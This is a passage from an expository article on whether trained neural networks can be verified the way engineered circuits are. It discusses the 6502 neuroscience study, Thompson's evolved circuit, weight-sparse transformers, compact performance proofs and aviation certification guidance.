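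Voltages in a real circuit vary, so the specification also sets tolerances. A gate might have to treat anything below 0.8 volts as 0 and anything above 2 volts as 1, across a stated range of temperatures. Each part must also trace back to a requirement. The adder is there because the chip has to add, and a part that serves no requirement needs an explanation. Finally, engineers check the circuit against its schematic. Software can extract the connections from a chip's layout and list any that are missing or extra. Equivalence checking can prove that two versions of a circuit give the same output on every input.

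A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰ possible ten-token inputs, or about 10⁴⁷. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. An adder for two 64-bit numbers and a carry also has too many inputs to test one by one (2¹²⁹, or about 7 × 10³⁸), but engineers can still verify it. They test the one-bit adder on its 8 cases, check that 64 copies are chained correctly, and infer that the chain adds correctly. The inference works because each copy affects the next only through the carry wire. A language model doesn't come divided into small, testable parts with such limited connections between them.

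### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Researchers can also test a method on a system whose design is known, to see whether it reveals how the system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

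| Method | Apparent finding | What is known from the design |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors are necessary for only one of the games | Transistors implement simple functions such as addition, not particular games |
| Compare switching with screen brightness | Some transistors closely track the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
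| Group transistors by their connections | There are several types | There is one physical type |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions have their own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | It does |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the read-write signal | The signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

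A satisfying account of the chip would explain how transistors form gates, gates form adders, and adders form the unit that does arithmetic. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

Several of the methods resemble those that researchers use on neural networks. Disabling a transistor is a form of ablation, and comparing its switching with screen brightness is much like labelling a neuron by what activates it. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" even passes a causal test, because the game won't start without that transistor. Jonas and Kording could reject the label because they already knew what the transistors do. Researchers who found the same result in a brain or a language model might have published it as a discovery.

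Researchers could have caught some of these errors without knowing the chip's design. If a transistor serves only Donkey Kong, disabling it should not affect a fourth game, but Jonas and Kording doubt that such findings would carry over to other games. A failed prediction would show only that the label was wrong, and researchers would still have to work out that the transistors form circuits such as adders.

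The study also left out some useful methods, including interchange interventions. These would suit a processor well because a researcher could overwrite a register with a different number and predict the new sum. Jonas and Kording suggest making the chip repeat a single operation or searching for adders directly. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches then in use.

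### A circuit that nobody designed

The parts of the 6502 have known functions because people designed them. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit whose parts nobody designed. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An evolutionary algorithm set the 1,800 bits that controlled a 10-by-10 block of cells on a reconfigurable chip. The algorithm tried 50 configurations at a time on the real chip, favoured those that separated the tones best, and recombined and mutated them to make the next generation.

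After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. It had no clock to time the tones, and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to measure. To find the working parts, Thompson fixed as many cells as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Thompson suspected that the cells without a path influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

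A schematic of the wires would therefore have omitted part of the mechanism. The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Thompson explains that human designers avoid such problems by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. The restrictions rule out many working circuits, including Thompson's, but they make it possible to verify the ones that remain.

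A neural network has no hidden physical connections of this kind, because its weights and operations fully determine the calculation, but a simple map can still omit pathways that its components share. For example, the rescaling step behind some self-repair lets one large contribution change the effect of all the others.

### Where trained networks fall short

Engineers can check a part against its specification to decide whether it is faulty, but the parts of a trained network have no specifications. Suppose a unit U is active on an English menu, contrary to its label. The researcher based that label on U's past activity, so the label may be wrong. Design documents can show that a transistor in a chip belongs to an adder, but U has no such documents because nobody chose its role.

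Testing parts in isolation is difficult because one part can have several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can contribute differently to many circuits. A test of U on French emails doesn't cover what U does in computer code. Self-repair is another difficulty, because other parts of the network may compensate when a researcher disables U.

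Networks also have no enforced interfaces. In the chain of adders, an engineer knows that one column affects the next only through the carry. In a transformer, every later layer can read from the whole residual stream, so a change to U might affect any later layer. The researcher has to find out which layers it does affect, and these may differ between prompts.

Tolerances are hard to set because training shapes behaviour only on the training data. An engineer can choose a temperature range for a chip and test the chip at both ends, but French text varies in length, spelling, subject and many other ways at once, so there is no single range with two ends to test. A network may also work well across the conditions that happened to occur in training and fail just outside them, as Thompson's circuit did.

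The only exact schematic to check a network against is its full list of weights, which people can't follow. An interpretability map is a simpler schematic, but many incompatible maps can match the same network, as the XOR enumeration showed.

### Obstacles of principle and of cost

Some of these obstacles would disappear if researchers had unlimited time and computing power. They could then run all 10⁴⁷ inputs, measure every unit on each one, and try every combination of interventions.

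Even then, the results wouldn't include a statement of what U is supposed to do, and researchers still couldn't use them to choose between two maps that make the same predictions about every input and intervention. More testing can't remove these limits on what researchers can claim, but verification is still possible. An engineer who finds an unmarked chip can measure it and write a data sheet with its inputs, outputs and tolerances. Later measurements can show that the data sheet is wrong, even if nobody ever learns what the chip was for. Researchers can likewise label U with a description of its measured behavior that later tests could show to be wrong.

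Engineers may also be able to verify a property without finding a role for every part. Later analysis of the evolved tone circuit never fully explained how it measured time, but it showed that each cycle of the input resets the circuit to a fixed state. The circuit is therefore very unlikely to drift gradually into failure.

Shared functions and open interfaces result partly from how developers build and train networks, so different training could reduce them. They are not purely a matter of principle or of cost.

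### Complete access and training history

Researchers have complete access to a network and can repeat a run exactly, but that does not by itself answer these objections, because complete access helps only if they know which experiments to run. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their simulated chip, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and the methods they tested still missed its organisation.

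Researchers have more control over a language model's inputs than Jonas and Kording had over the chip's. Jonas and Kording could only start whole games, each of which used many functions at once. Someone studying a language model can write two prompts that differ by a single word and isolate a much smaller part of the computation.

Another reply is that training itself gives a network's parts their functions, as functional theories of content suggest. Researchers could look for these functions in copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

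Thompson's circuit suggests a limit to this reply. Selection explains why the unconnected cells are there, since the circuit scored worse without them. But we can't work out what any one cell does just from knowing that selection favoured circuits that separate two tones. Likewise, a training history may show that U helped to reduce the loss without showing how.

### Networks trained to be easier to check

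Developers can instead restrict a network during training, much as designers restrict a circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

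They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the model held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so it was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

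The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark.

This is close to an engineer's schematic but narrower in scope. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues also found that some nodes don't have exactly the same meaning across all the training data. Before accepting these components for general use, an engineer would want to know what the other 32 connections do.

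Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. The same two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, so the model incorrectly writes one.

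Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model write two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Here the map provided something like a tolerance, because it showed which inputs would cause a failure and why.

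The July 2026 follow-up on individual parameters found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. An engineer could therefore check some connections directly instead of inferring their role from the units at either end.

Sparse models have these benefits, but Gao and colleagues estimate that the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

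Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. This shows that the translated change can control the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. They call the results preliminary.

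They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, more computing power wouldn't produce a readable map, but it might still help researchers verify particular properties.

### Proving how well a network performs

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretability maps to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. On average, the models answered correctly on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

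Each model has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number just below it, then copies the numbers it attends to. The largest number therefore has the most influence on the answer.

A proof in this study has two parts. One is a calculation, C, that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is an argument that for any model M with this architecture,

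C(M) ≤ the true accuracy of M.

The calculation then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the models to shorten the calculation.

| How the proof works | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
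| Also use the account of attention and copying to group cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It works because these transformers must be right on an input if they are right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. The third proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by treating sufficiently small numbers as a group and assuming the worst case within the group.

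The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee weakens because a shorter proof has to use the worst case for whatever it doesn't calculate. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 5 and 0 in one case, and 1 and 4 in another, so their total is 5 both times. A proof that finds the minimum for each part separately can guarantee a total of only 1 + 0 = 1, even though the two minimums never occur together.

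Such losses grow quickly when many small errors combine. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. Gross and colleagues found this problem even in their one-layer models. When they simplified several matrices separately, the guaranteed limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical error, which would allow shorter arguments but no longer guarantee a minimum.

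A proof can also help to test the map it is based on. In some models, attention depended almost entirely on the size of each number, as the map described. For proofs of the same length, these models tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy than models that fitted the map less well. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations of a network's causal mechanism, whatever method produced them.

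A guarantee can be low even when the map is right. Better treatment of worst cases raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, although the basic account of attention and copying stayed the same. Proofs also need an exact definition of success and of the inputs that count. Finding the largest of four numbers can be defined this way, but nobody has an equivalent definition for "gives helpful medical advice". Even a perfect proof of accuracy could come from running the network on every input, which would establish nothing about its mechanism.

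### What aviation standards ask for

Aviation regulators already have to decide what evidence to accept when nobody can trace a network's behaviour to its individual parts. For ordinary software, engineers trace requirements to lines of code and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why these methods don't work for neural networks. Engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights, and because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, a single test can achieve 100% coverage while checking almost none of the network's behaviour.

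*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard from the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the same gap in trained networks, whose low-level design is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training and that the resulting model meets its requirements.

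| Standard for a designed system | Evidence that EASA's guidance asks for |
|---|---|
| Trace each requirement to a part | Records that link the model to its data, training runs and version |
| Test each part | Tests of the whole model on independent data that reflect real operating conditions |
| Stay within tolerances | A defined operating domain, measurable bounds on generalisation, and tests with noise and unusual conditions |
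| Match the schematic | Evidence that moving the model from the training computer to the aircraft hasn't degraded its behaviour |

EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) shows how these checks fit into development. Engineers often draw the development process as a V, with requirements and design down one side and the matching tests up the other. For machine learning, the V becomes a W, with extra stages to manage the data and verify the training. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) adds that operators should monitor a system in service for worse performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour.

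This evidence doesn't yet justify every use. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not initially accept machine learning in components at the two highest levels of safety assurance, A and B. The draft industry standard likewise excludes levels A and B, and it covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment. SAE International and EUROCAE had hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

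In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance for more ambitious uses, covering reinforcement learning and operations where the human user may be absent. A separate EASA proposal would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The guidance so far concentrates on objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use, and that tracing a system's operating conditions through to its neural networks remains difficult.

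The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses neural networks case by case. One early case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It falls under level D, a low level of safety assurance, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the regulator on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers presumably have correct answers to compare its outputs with. No conventional algorithm exists for most of what a general-purpose language model does, and the model's operating conditions would be very hard to define.

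European guidance includes a role for explanations, but they don't have to cover every part. Developers and certifiers need enough detail to justify the model's behaviour, while pilots need enough to use its output properly. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps as one possible technique for vision systems. Some widely used heatmap methods failed the random-weights test described earlier, so a regulator who accepts heatmaps as evidence should also ask for that test.

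An interpretability map could also help developers define an operating domain. Before anyone had tested long lists, the bracket circuit showed that the model would fail on them. A developer could use such a finding to set a maximum length and test inputs above and below it.
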